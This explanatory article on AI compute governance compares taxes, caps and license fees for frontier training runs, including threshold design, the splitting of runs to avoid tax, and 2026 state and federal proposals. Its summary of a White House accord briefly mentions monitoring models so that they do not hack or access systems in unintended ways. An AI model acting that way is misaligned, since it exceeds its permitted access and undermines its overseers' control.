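# Combining compute taxes, license fees and tradable permits for AI training

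## Taxes, caps and licenses, and why anyone would combine them

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing, so governments that want to slow or steer the technology can try to do so by regulating computing. They can raise its price with a tax, limit it with a cap, or require developers to hold a license before they train. A hybrid here means any design that combines a price on computing with a limit or a license: a tax on only the largest training runs, a license whose fee funds the regulator, computing permits that companies can trade, a cap that loosens once permits reach a set price, or a hard cap combined with a tax. No government appears to use any of these for AI training, so most of the evidence comes from economic models and from older regulation of carbon, drugs and chemicals.

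### What there is to tax or limit

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model, and its size is the total number of FLOP it takes. If a specialized chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as long, or ten times as many chips.

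Legislators have written both figures into law. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The frontier AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025 start at 10^26. Crossing one of these compute thresholds brings duties such as safety evaluations or incident reports, but the developer pays no tax and needs no permission to continue.

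*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains why lawmakers like training compute as a measure. Developers cannot train without computing, they can estimate the amount beforehand, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. The article also describes compute as a rough measure that does not track every risk and works best as a filter to show regulators where to look more closely.

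Developers use their chips for more than training runs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a laboratory's computing into three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In his illustrative scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts 50 percent into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and the remaining 45 percent into serving customers. Inference is running a finished model, whether for customers or inside the company. R&D compute is all the computing that goes into building better models, including failed experiments and small trial runs.

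The legal thresholds cover only some of this. Published estimates of "training compute" usually include just the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. Under the AI Act, the count also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

### What each instrument fixes

Take a developer that plans a run of 2×10^26 FLOP, and let computing cost $1 per 10^18 FLOP, so that the bill comes to $200 million. (The prices are invented, and chosen to be round.)

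A tax sets the price of computing but lets developers decide how much to use. For example, a 50 percent tax raises the bill for a $200 million training run to $300 million. If the developer expects the model to earn $1 billion, it will pay the tax and train at full size. The government collects $100 million without reducing this developer's computing, though the tax may lead a rival that expects to earn less to cut back.

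A cap of 10^26 FLOP per run cuts the planned run in half, however much the model would have earned. The cap makes the quantity of compute certain, but the government will find it hard to tell whether it cost the developer very little or a fortune.

A license sets conditions instead of fixing either number. A developer may train a model of any size if it can show, for instance, that the model is hard to steal and that outside testers have examined it for dangerous abilities.

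Each of these has an obvious weakness. A tax will not stop a company that is both rich and careless. A cap treats careful and careless companies alike, and it loosens over time because better algorithms get more out of each operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements have had the same effect as doubling training budgets every nine months. At that rate, a developer held to the same number of FLOP could do after a year what had previously needed about 2.5 times as many. A license does not limit total compute, since any number of companies may meet the conditions, and it needs a regulator competent enough to check that they do. Much of the appeal of hybrids is that one instrument can make up for another's weakness.

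### Taxing chips and taxing their use

"Compute tax" can mean a charge on owning chips or a charge on using them. A developer that pays an annual tax on each chip it owns owes the same amount whether the chips train a new model or answer customers' questions. The tax discourages it from buying as many chips, but gives it no reason to shift the ones it has from training to serving customers. A charge per FLOP of training would give it that reason, because it could lower its bill by training less and serving customers more. This charge would be harder to collect, since an inspector can count the chips in a building but has to look at what they are doing to know whether they are training a model.

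Economists who study AI taxes draw the line mainly for another reason, revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a working paper for the Brookings Institution, treat a tax on computing hardware as a tax on capital, and a tax on AI output (the tokens, or fragments of text, that a model generates) as a tax on consumption if it falls on the final customer. As long as people are the main consumers in the economy, they prefer the consumption tax. They rely on a classic result of public finance that a government raising revenue should avoid taxing the inputs businesses use to produce things, because such taxes reduce total output. *The future of tax policy* (2026), their version for general readers, compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

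Their view changes for a hypothetical later stage in which AI systems own capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, and taxing capital would become the main source of revenue. Their calculation of the best rate does not include danger from AI. In the simplest version of their model, the rate is one minus the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's, so a weight of 0.96 gives a rate of 4 percent.

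That omission matters here because Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to exempt AI development from compute taxes, while a government trying to slow dangerous training would want to tax it. The two positions are compatible because the taxes have different purposes. A tax meant to correct a harm should equal the damage that one more unit of the activity does to other people, a principle that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. If an extra 10^24 FLOP of training imposes a real risk on the public, the case for leaving production inputs untaxed is no longer enough to justify exempting that training.

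The economist Brian Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle but doubts that it supports a compute tax. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), he notes that computing may have spillovers that help others, such as cheaper chips and later inventions, in which case the right policy could be a subsidy. He is wary of claims about spillovers in either direction because people can assert whatever suits them. His practical objections seem harder to answer. Companies could avoid a narrow legal definition of taxable computing by relabeling what they do, while a broad definition would cover everything with a processor. A tax in one country would also give developers a reason to train in another.

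### Weitzman's rule

Suppose a government has decided roughly how much training compute it wants developers to forgo. If it knew exactly what this would cost them, it could get the same result from a tax or a cap. But developers know much better than the government what a training run is worth. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which instrument does better when the regulator lacks this kind of information.

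His argument uses two curves. The marginal benefit of restraint is the harm avoided when developers forgo one more unit of computing. It falls as restraint grows, so its slope, B″, is negative. The marginal cost is what developers lose by forgoing that unit. It rises because they give up their least valuable runs first, so its slope, C″, is positive. The regulator sets its tax or cap where it expects the curves to cross. Suppose a new training method then makes every unit of computing more valuable, so that restraint costs θ more per unit than the regulator expected. Developers can see this change, but the regulator cannot. Across such surprises, θ has mean zero and variance σ².

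Under a cap, nothing moves. Under a tax, developers respond by forgoing less, until the cost of the last unit forgone again equals the tax. Restraint falls by θ/C″. That saves money at a moment when restraint is expensive, a gain of θ²/(2C″) once the planned value of the lost restraint cancels out of both sides. It also leaves the public with less protection than planned, and because protection is worth more when there is less of it, this adds a loss of −B″θ²/(2C″²). Subtract the loss from the gain, average over all possible surprises, and the advantage of the tax over the cap is

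**σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)**

A positive result favors the tax, and a negative one favors the cap. The sign depends only on B″ + C″, and therefore on which curve is steeper. The variance determines the size of the loss from a wrong choice.

Suppose the surprise is +2 or −2 with equal probability, so σ² = 4, and let C″ = 2. Under the tax, restraint falls by one unit when it costs more than expected and rises by one unit when it costs less. The gain on the cost side is 1 in both cases. If B″ = −6, the loss on the benefit side is 3, for a total of −2, so the cap is better. If B″ = −1, the loss is 0.5, for a total of +0.5, so the tax is better.

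Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, found that when several jurisdictions' pollution harms one another, each should still follow this rule and compare its own two slopes, as long as the uncertainties in different places are independent. That condition looks doubtful for AI, since a new training method would probably raise the value of computing everywhere at once.

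The formula also assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about danger, which may not hold for AI. A breakthrough that makes computing more valuable to developers may also make the resulting models more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would then hold back less just when the public most needs restraint. The correction subtracts the covariance of the two surprises, divided by C″, from the tax's advantage. In the example where that advantage was 0.5, a covariance of 1 would be enough to eliminate it.

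There is no agreed estimate of either slope for AI training. The benefit curve would be steep if danger jumped at some scale. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a harmless jump of this sort. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose sharply at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Other researchers reply that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. If danger also grows smoothly, the benefit curve could be fairly flat.

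The cost curve matters just as much. If B″ stays at −1, as in the case where the tax did better, but C″ is 0.5 instead of 2, the formula gives −4, which means the tax does much worse. With such a flat cost curve, developers react strongly to small changes in value, so the same surprise moves restraint by four units instead of one.

A regulator that knows neither slope can still choose the instrument with the better expected result. If B″ is either −6 or −1 and C″ is 2, that is the cap whenever the chance of the steep case exceeds 20 percent. But whichever instrument the regulator picks will be the wrong one in some of the cases it thought possible, and this is the main theoretical argument for a hybrid. The slopes may also differ from one part of the range to another. Extra training might add little danger up to some point and a great deal beyond it, in which case a tax could apply over the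 gentle part of the range and a cap over the steep part. If the greater fear is that a cap will prove ruinously expensive, the regulator can sell extra permits at a set price.

Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps does not cover licenses. It treats every unit of restraint as equally useful, which is plainly false for AI because the same number of FLOP can produce a well-guarded model or a badly guarded one. License conditions have to address that difference, whether the slopes of the marginal cost and benefit curves favor a tax or a cap.

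### The position in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, slowing AI development had become a mainstream request, but hardly anyone proposed using prices to do it. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, says both companies endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify the tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

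The government was already intervening, but after training. Fortune (2026) described two months in which officials restricted the release of finished systems, with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Such measures may make training less profitable, but they do not limit it.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is the most detailed answer to the letter. Its central option would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The group also considers a temporary pause, a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research, and a ceiling on the risk that each company may run.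 All of these are limits or conditions rather than taxes. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

What the companies signed that month was something else. On September 29 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

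- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

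The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though its text allows that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Gan observes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast laboratories develop AI, and in his model it does not slow the race. The accord's terms resemble license conditions, but there is no regulator who could refuse a license.

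At the same time, there was a separate debate about taxing AI, mostly over revenue and jobs. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, had told The Wall Street Journal that a compute tax was a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a remark that Albrecht quotes and attacks. Korinek told the same newspaper that such a tax would raise only a little money. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed any tax on AI use, tokens or computing in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), arguing that it would make AI more expensive to adopt.

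At least two surveys of ways to tax AI had appeared by October. Brookings published *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, compiled *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Ten of his options concern data centers, including their electricity, water and property. Two concern chips, and the rest include a token tax, a tax on layoffs and higher taxes on capital gains. He wants taxes to raise money, discourage speculative investment and check the power of large companies.

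Judging by their titles, none of the 34 is a tax on training runs. Several would unintentionally raise the cost of training, because they tax computer equipment or a data center's electricity, but they would also raise the cost of every chatbot reply from the same data center.

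## A tax only on training runs above a threshold

A tax only on very large training runs would not directly apply to those chatbot replies. The few developers whose runs exceed the threshold would pay it. A hospital that uses a model, a student who uses a chatbot and a university group that trains a small model would owe nothing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this case in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* (2023), responding to a suggestion for a small tax on API calls, the requests that other software sends to a model. He objected that a single call carries little risk and usually benefits someone, while the greatest danger comes from training ever larger models. A tax per call could even add to that danger by encouraging developers to build the most powerful model they could, so that each call was worth the tax. He preferred a tax on training runs that rises "in super-linear fashion",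 meaning faster than the size of the run.

He also expected the tax to be easier to enforce. Inspectors cannot watch every computer that might be running a model, but large training runs are few and conspicuous. If inspectors miss one, the authorities can still check whether someone paid the tax on a model once it is in use. A government worried about the model itself would want to collect the tax before the run starts, since taxing it afterward cannot undo the training. He also thought that companies dodging the tax would do so "in ways that we are likely to prefer". That is plausible if they train smaller models, but much less so if they train the same model in pieces.

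Faivre and Cen (2026), two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, give the economic reasoning in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as the Brookings paper. They argue that a government should tax use when harm grows with use, but should tax production when the harm arises there and is hard to reverse. The production tax would typically be an excise, which is a tax on one specific good, input or activity. They also mention a practical advantage in the United States, where Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority, while most other legislation can need 60 votes in the Senate.

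Yet they do not recommend an excise on large runs. They write that size cutoffs are "brittle and invite restructuring around the cutoff". For the risks of large models they suggest taxing unusually high profits instead, though they admit that this puts no price on any particular harmful act. Such a tax may also fail to slow training, because a developer that spends everything it earns on its next run may have no unusual profit to tax, however large the run.

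### A formula for the tax

Sammet and Wale (2023) turn this idea into a formula in *Data Taxation*, which they wrote at a hackathon and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. A flat fee per byte of training data would be simple, but it would also tax harmless work, such as medical imaging or a count of the most common English words on the internet. So they multiply the amount of data by the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts. The product roughly tracks training compute, because training takes a few operations per parameter for each piece of data.

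For a model with P parameters and D bytes of training data, the fee is

**Φ(P, D) = max(γ × P × D − E, 0)**

Here γ is a price that varies with the type of data, and E is an exempt amount that spares small projects. Someone who further trains an existing model pays the fee for the finished model minus the fee for the original.

As an illustration, Sammet and Wale set E to zero and choose γ so that ChatGPT, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, would owe $1 billion, by their estimate 200 times the cost of the training run. At the same γ, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents. The calibration is loose because the 45 terabytes were the raw text behind GPT-3, most of which OpenAI filtered out before training. Legislators would have to specify whether the tax applied to the data collected or the data used.

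Their fee rises linearly with parameters and with data, whereas Mowshowitz wanted a steeper curve. Suppose a model of the size that regulators consider dangerous would owe $1 trillion, and then someone finds a way to get the same abilities from half the parameters. Under a linear fee the bill would still be $500 billion, which nobody would pay. Under an exponential fee it might fall by a factor of a million. This is a good argument against exponential fees but a weak one against milder curves, because a fee that rose with the square of the parameters would still be $250 billion.

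The forum's commenters had more basic objections. One thought carbon taxes were a poor analogy, because a thousand drivers do a thousand times the damage of one, while the first company to train a new generation of model adds far more risk than those that later match it. The commenter suggested taxing only models with at least, say, 30 percent as many parameters as the current leading model, but added that with perhaps five serious contenders, it might be simpler to require each to get permission from an international body. Sammet and Wale replied that they had been having similar thoughts.

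A moving threshold of this kind requires knowing the leading model's size, which is often a trade secret. OpenAI never confirmed the commenter's figure of about 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4.

Another commenter pointed out that developers could rent computers in a permissive country, or train a large model as separate components and combine them afterward. Sammet and Wale questioned whether anyone could build the most capable systems that way.

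### Two schedules

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the tax is $0.70 per 10^18 FLOP. If the computing itself costs $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP, about the cost on a chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the tax raises the price of the computing it covers by half. An *excess tax* covers only the FLOP above the threshold, while a *whole-run tax* covers every FLOP in a run that crosses it.

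| Size of run (FLOP) | Cost of computing | Excess tax | Whole-run tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01×10^26 | $141.4 million | $0.7 million | $70.7 million |
| 1.5×10^26 | $210 million | $35 million | $105 million |
| 3×10^26 | $420 million | $140 million | $210 million |

Above the threshold, the whole-run tax equals the excess tax plus a fixed $70 million fee. Each additional FLOP therefore adds the same amount to a developer's bill under either schedule. The excess tax is also closer to what Mowshowitz asked for. When a run doubles from 1.5×10^26 to 3×10^26 FLOP, the excess tax quadruples, while the whole-run tax only doubles.

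The entry fee matters most to developers near the threshold. Going from 10^26 to 1.01×10^26 adds $1.4 million in computing costs and, under the whole-run tax, $70.7 million in tax, so hardly any developer would do it.

How much developers would cut their runs depends on how much a larger run is worth to them. Suppose each doubling of a run is worth the same amount to its developer, and that one developer would train at 2×10^26 FLOP if there were no tax. Under the excess tax, it cuts the run to 1.33×10^26 and pays $23 million. The whole-run tax on a run of that size would be $93 million, and the developer would be about $59 million better off stopping at 10^26 and paying no tax. On the same assumption, the whole-run tax leads every developer that would otherwise have trained between 10^26 and about 2.9×10^26 to stop at 10^26, and nobody trains a run between 10^26 and 1.9×10^26. The excess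 tax also keeps some developers at 10^26, but only those that had planned runs of up to 1.5×10^26, and it leaves no gap in run sizes above the threshold.

The largest developers behave the same way under both taxes. One that would have trained at 6×10^26 cuts back to 4×10^26 in either case, though it pays $70 million more under the whole-run tax. The entry fee therefore holds back mid-sized developers but not the largest ones.

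Taxing the whole run once it crosses the threshold could be worthwhile if models suddenly became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research finding identifies that as the level at which catastrophic risk becomes likely. Without such a finding, taxing only the excess compute looks like the better default. It also makes honest mistakes cheaper, since a developer that miscounts by 1 percent near the threshold gets its tax bill wrong by $0.7 million instead of $70.7 million.

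A developer that keeps its training run below the threshold may also find other ways to get the capabilities of a larger run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computing per answer can, within limits, make up for using about 100 times less computing in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, though it was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

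### Bunching at other thresholds

Economists call this crowding just below a threshold *bunching*, and they have measured it in several taxes. The British value-added tax (VAT) works much like a whole-run tax. A business whose turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 for years, has to register and charge VAT on its taxable sales generally, not just on those above the threshold. From a chart of business sizes in 2018–19, Tax Policy Associates estimated that more than 26,000 businesses were just below the threshold because of it. To stay below it, some contractors stop working in February, and some accountants stay in separate firms instead of combining, much as a developer might split a training run.

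The University of Warwick's *Is the VAT threshold in the UK too high?* (2022) describes a study of tax records for all UK firms over eleven years. Growth in turnover began to slow about £20,000 below the threshold and fell by up to 2 percentage points a year, as much as a quarter of the growth rate. Firms that crossed the threshold showed no burst of growth to make up for the slowdown, so they do not seem to have been waiting for a good moment to cross.

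However, some of the firms bunched below the threshold appear to be hiding sales rather than limiting them. VoxEU's *Efficiency and welfare costs of VAT* compared firms' costs with their reported sales and found that unregistered companies just below the threshold had suspiciously high costs for the sales they reported. An AI developer could similarly train past the threshold and report a lower number. A regulator that saw several runs reported at 9.9×10^25 FLOP would need to know whether the developers had limited their training or underreported it.

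Carmakers are more like AI laboratories than plumbers and accountants are, because they are large companies whose engineers can adjust a measured quantity very finely. The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy gets worse. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that manufacturers tuned their ratings precisely enough to land just on the favorable side of a step. AI developers can plan the size of a run in advance, so there is little reason to expect them to be less precise.

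The size of the jump in tax at the threshold also matters. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A center just over that threshold, running at full load, would owe about $88,000 a year. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 10^18 FLOP takes roughly one kilowatt-hour, so the bill would charge about one cent for computation that the example above taxes at 70 cents. Few companies would redesign a data center or train less to avoid so small a tax.

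### Splitting a run and adding it up again

Developers can avoid the tax without training less. Instead of one run of 3×10^26 FLOP, a company can carry out three stages of 10^26, with each later stage starting from the model saved at the end of the previous one. No stage exceeds the threshold, so the company owes nothing instead of $140 million or $210 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that training runs routinely fail and restart from a saved copy, so the engineering is familiar, and a split run may look much like an interrupted one in the data center's records.

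One remedy is to count the computing used to train the earlier models that a model was built from, along with its own. The EU's AI Act already refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Sammet and Wale's subtraction turns the same idea into a tax. At each stage, the developer pays the tax on all the model's computing so far, minus the tax on its computing before that stage. For the three stages, the developer would pay nothing, $70 million and $70 million under the excess tax, or nothing, $140 million and $70 million under the whole-run tax. The totals match those for a single run, so the developer saves nothing by splitting it.

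An appendix to *Data Taxation* suggests applying the fee only to the newly added data, as a shortcut. This gives the right answer if there is no exempt amount, but if there is one, every stage gets its own exemption and the three-stage run again escapes the fee.

Counting by lineage has drawbacks, some of which affect the small users the threshold should protect. Suppose a startup uses 10^22 FLOP to adapt a freely available model that took 2×10^26 FLOP to train. The model is already above the threshold, so the startup owes $7,000. The tax is small, but the startup has to find out how much computing went into someone else's model and file a return. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on any kind of training could push companies toward off-the-shelf models and discourage useful adaptation.

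Lawmakers could ignore small amounts of additional training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated an adapted version of a large model as newly covered only if the adaptation took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They chose that figure because the gain in general performance, about 2 percent, became statistically significant when fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. Their proposal was meant for a reporting rule, where little money was at stake.

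Under a tax, each of these allowances would give developers another threshold to stay just below. Under SB 1047's allowance, a developer could add just under 3×10^25 FLOP at a time and avoid up to $21 million in tax each round. A 15 percent rule would be worse if it compared each round only with the model used as its starting point, because five rounds at 14.9 percent would double the total computing without any round exceeding the allowance. The law would have to require a running total for each model and apply the allowance once.

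Lineage is also hard to define. In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one, so only text passes between them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related kinds of reuse can cut the computing needed by up to a factor of ten, and they want regulators to allow for the saving. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case. If a large model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a small model, is the small model a descendant? Tax inspectors would have to rule on such questions with tens of millions of dollars at stake.

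Governments could avoid most of them by adding up a company's computing instead of a model's. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI regulation in general should apply to large developers and not to particular models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The same reasoning applies to a tax. The government would add up all the computing a company uses for training in a year and exempt the first 10^26 FLOP of that total. If the three stages all take place in the same year, the excess tax is again $140 million, regardless of which models count as descendants of others.

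A company that starts a run of 2×10^26 FLOP in October and finishes it in March can do half the computing in each calendar year and owe nothing, unless the law uses a rolling twelve-month total. Companies could also spread the work over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, for instance in banking and labor law, and because so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would stand out. If one company publishes a model and an unrelated company continues training it, a lineage rule would count their training together, but a company total would not.

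A company total also weakens the original case for the tax, which was to charge for large runs and spare small ones. Under the excess tax, a developer that trains ten separate models of 2×10^25 FLOP in a year owes $70 million, the same as a developer that trains a single model of 2×10^26 FLOP, although none of the ten comes near the threshold. If the government is worried about single large models, it should tax by lineage and keep the company total as a backstop against artificial splits. It has better reason to make the company total the main rule if it thinks the danger comes from a laboratory's whole research effort. Either way, it must decide which work counts as training, since developers will be tempted to relabel some of it.

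### Objections to taxing an input

Economists who criticize compute taxes usually mean a broader tax than this one. Albrecht argues that a tax on the chips that train a model raises the cost of every product that uses the model, from drug discovery to accounting. He adds that a narrow tax needs a very high rate to raise significant revenue, and that the economic waste from a tax grows with the square of the rate. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), emphasizes productivity, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to grow by only 1.4 percent a year until 2035, less than half the rate common in the 1960s. ITIF looks to AI for much of the improvement and fears that a tax would discourage small firms in particular.

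Supporters of a threshold can reply that small firms do not train models with 10^26 FLOP. Nobody would owe tax for running a weather forecast, and the law would not have to cover everything with a processor. This is a fair answer to much of the criticism. But exempting users does not protect them from the cascade, because many of them rely on models trained in the taxed runs.

The direct cost to them may be modest. The developer pays the tax once per model, however many people use it. If a model generates a quadrillion tokens before its successor replaces it, $140 million of tax comes to 14 cents per million tokens. The tax does not raise the cost of producing each additional reply, so Albrecht's comparison with tariffs, which compound at each step of a supply chain, applies only loosely.

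Delay is probably the larger drawback. If the tax works, better models arrive later, and everyone who would have gained from them waits, including people who don't pay the tax. For supporters, that delay is the tax's whole purpose, so the dispute is about whether the harm avoided outweighs the productivity lost. ITIF does not weigh catastrophic risk, and neither Mowshowitz nor Sammet and Wale estimate the losses from delay.

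Revenue is a poor reason to choose this tax. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* notes that a tax that sharply reduces an activity also shrinks its own base. The developer in the example that drops from 2×10^26 FLOP to 10^26 pays nothing. Even Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026), a blogger's defense of taxing AI hardware against Albrecht, concedes that the economic losses would be significant. It supports such a tax for an emergency in which other taxes are already raising nearly all they can and the government still faces a debt spiral. A tax on a handful of developers, all trying to get below the threshold, would be an odd choice for that emergency.

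The threshold does not discourage companies from moving training abroad and may make them more likely to do so. ITIF says AI companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centers, and that an American tax would move development without slowing it worldwide. The taxed companies would be among the largest and best able to move, and a training run, unlike a chatbot service, does not need to be near its customers. Mowshowitz's fallback of asking whether someone paid tax on a model could help. A government could charge the same tax on any model sold in its territory, wherever it was trained, though it would then have to verify a FLOP count from a foreign data center. The tax would still miss models that a company trains and uses only in its own laboratories abroad.

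## Licenses whose fees pay for the regulator

Checking license conditions takes more skilled inspectors than checking a FLOP count. Few people can judge a laboratory's security or its tests for dangerous abilities, and most of them could earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

The US government has a small technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models but does not license them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the center's funding at about $15 million a year, part of it a loan. The institute estimates that even a minimal version of the center needs $26 million, and that doing everything the administration has assigned to it would take $84 million. Each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads.

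A license fee can pay for the regulator's examiners by charging the handful of very rich companies that create the need for them, rather than taxpayers. If the regulator may spend the fees directly, it also does not have to ask the legislature for a budget every year.

### What the laws and bills charge

New York is closest to collecting such a fee. Its governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fee applies to those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2027, these companies must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering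 the law in order to develop or operate such a model in the state.

The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office that receives it has no power to turn away a developer that files and pays, so New York is charging for registration and not for a license. The penalty for failing to file is also light. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives it as $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a full year of that penalty equals about six hours of revenue.

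The new office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and had opened registration by mid-November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

California came close to a similar arrangement two years earlier with SB 1047. The July 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers for its reasonable costs, including a fee for each annual safety certification. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a critical newsletter post, expected a staff in the dozens and guessed that each filing would cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. That is little for a developer spending over $100 million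 on a training run, the bill's threshold. But the division could not have spent the fees until the legislature appropriated them, so it would still have depended on the yearly budget.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a more ambitious scheme, a proposed state ballot initiative for a commission that could delay increases in the abilities of a company's AI systems. The companies it regulated would fund it entirely, through a registration fee and then annual payments of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue or, in some cases, an amount based on their research spending in the state. The analysts expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The state could lend it up to $10 million to get started.

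The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would also make registration and a fee a condition of developing frontier models. The fee may cover only the cost of keeping the register, but the official who keeps it would also have much larger jobs, such as writing safety rules and licensing the private organizations that would assess the biggest developers. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill sets aside no money for these jobs. An earlier draft had authorized broader fees and $100 million a year for three years.

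The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill by an advocacy group, comes closest to a true license. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it section by section in *RTFB*. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for their hardware, for training, for holding the finished model and for releasing it. A new agency would score each application and could refuse it. Applicants would pay a fee, with exemptions for research, open-source models and simple cases, but the bill does not specify an amount.

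| Proposal | Who pays | What the fee covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | All costs of administering the law | A share of the costs, by an unstated formula |
| SB 1047, July 2024 draft | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Reasonable costs of the division | Not stated |
| California initiative | Companies the commission finds to be covered | The whole commission | Up to 0.5 percent of California revenue |
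| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI | The register only | Enough to cover its cost |
| Center for AI Policy bill | Permit applicants, with exemptions | Permit applications | Not stated |

### The federal review that charges nothing

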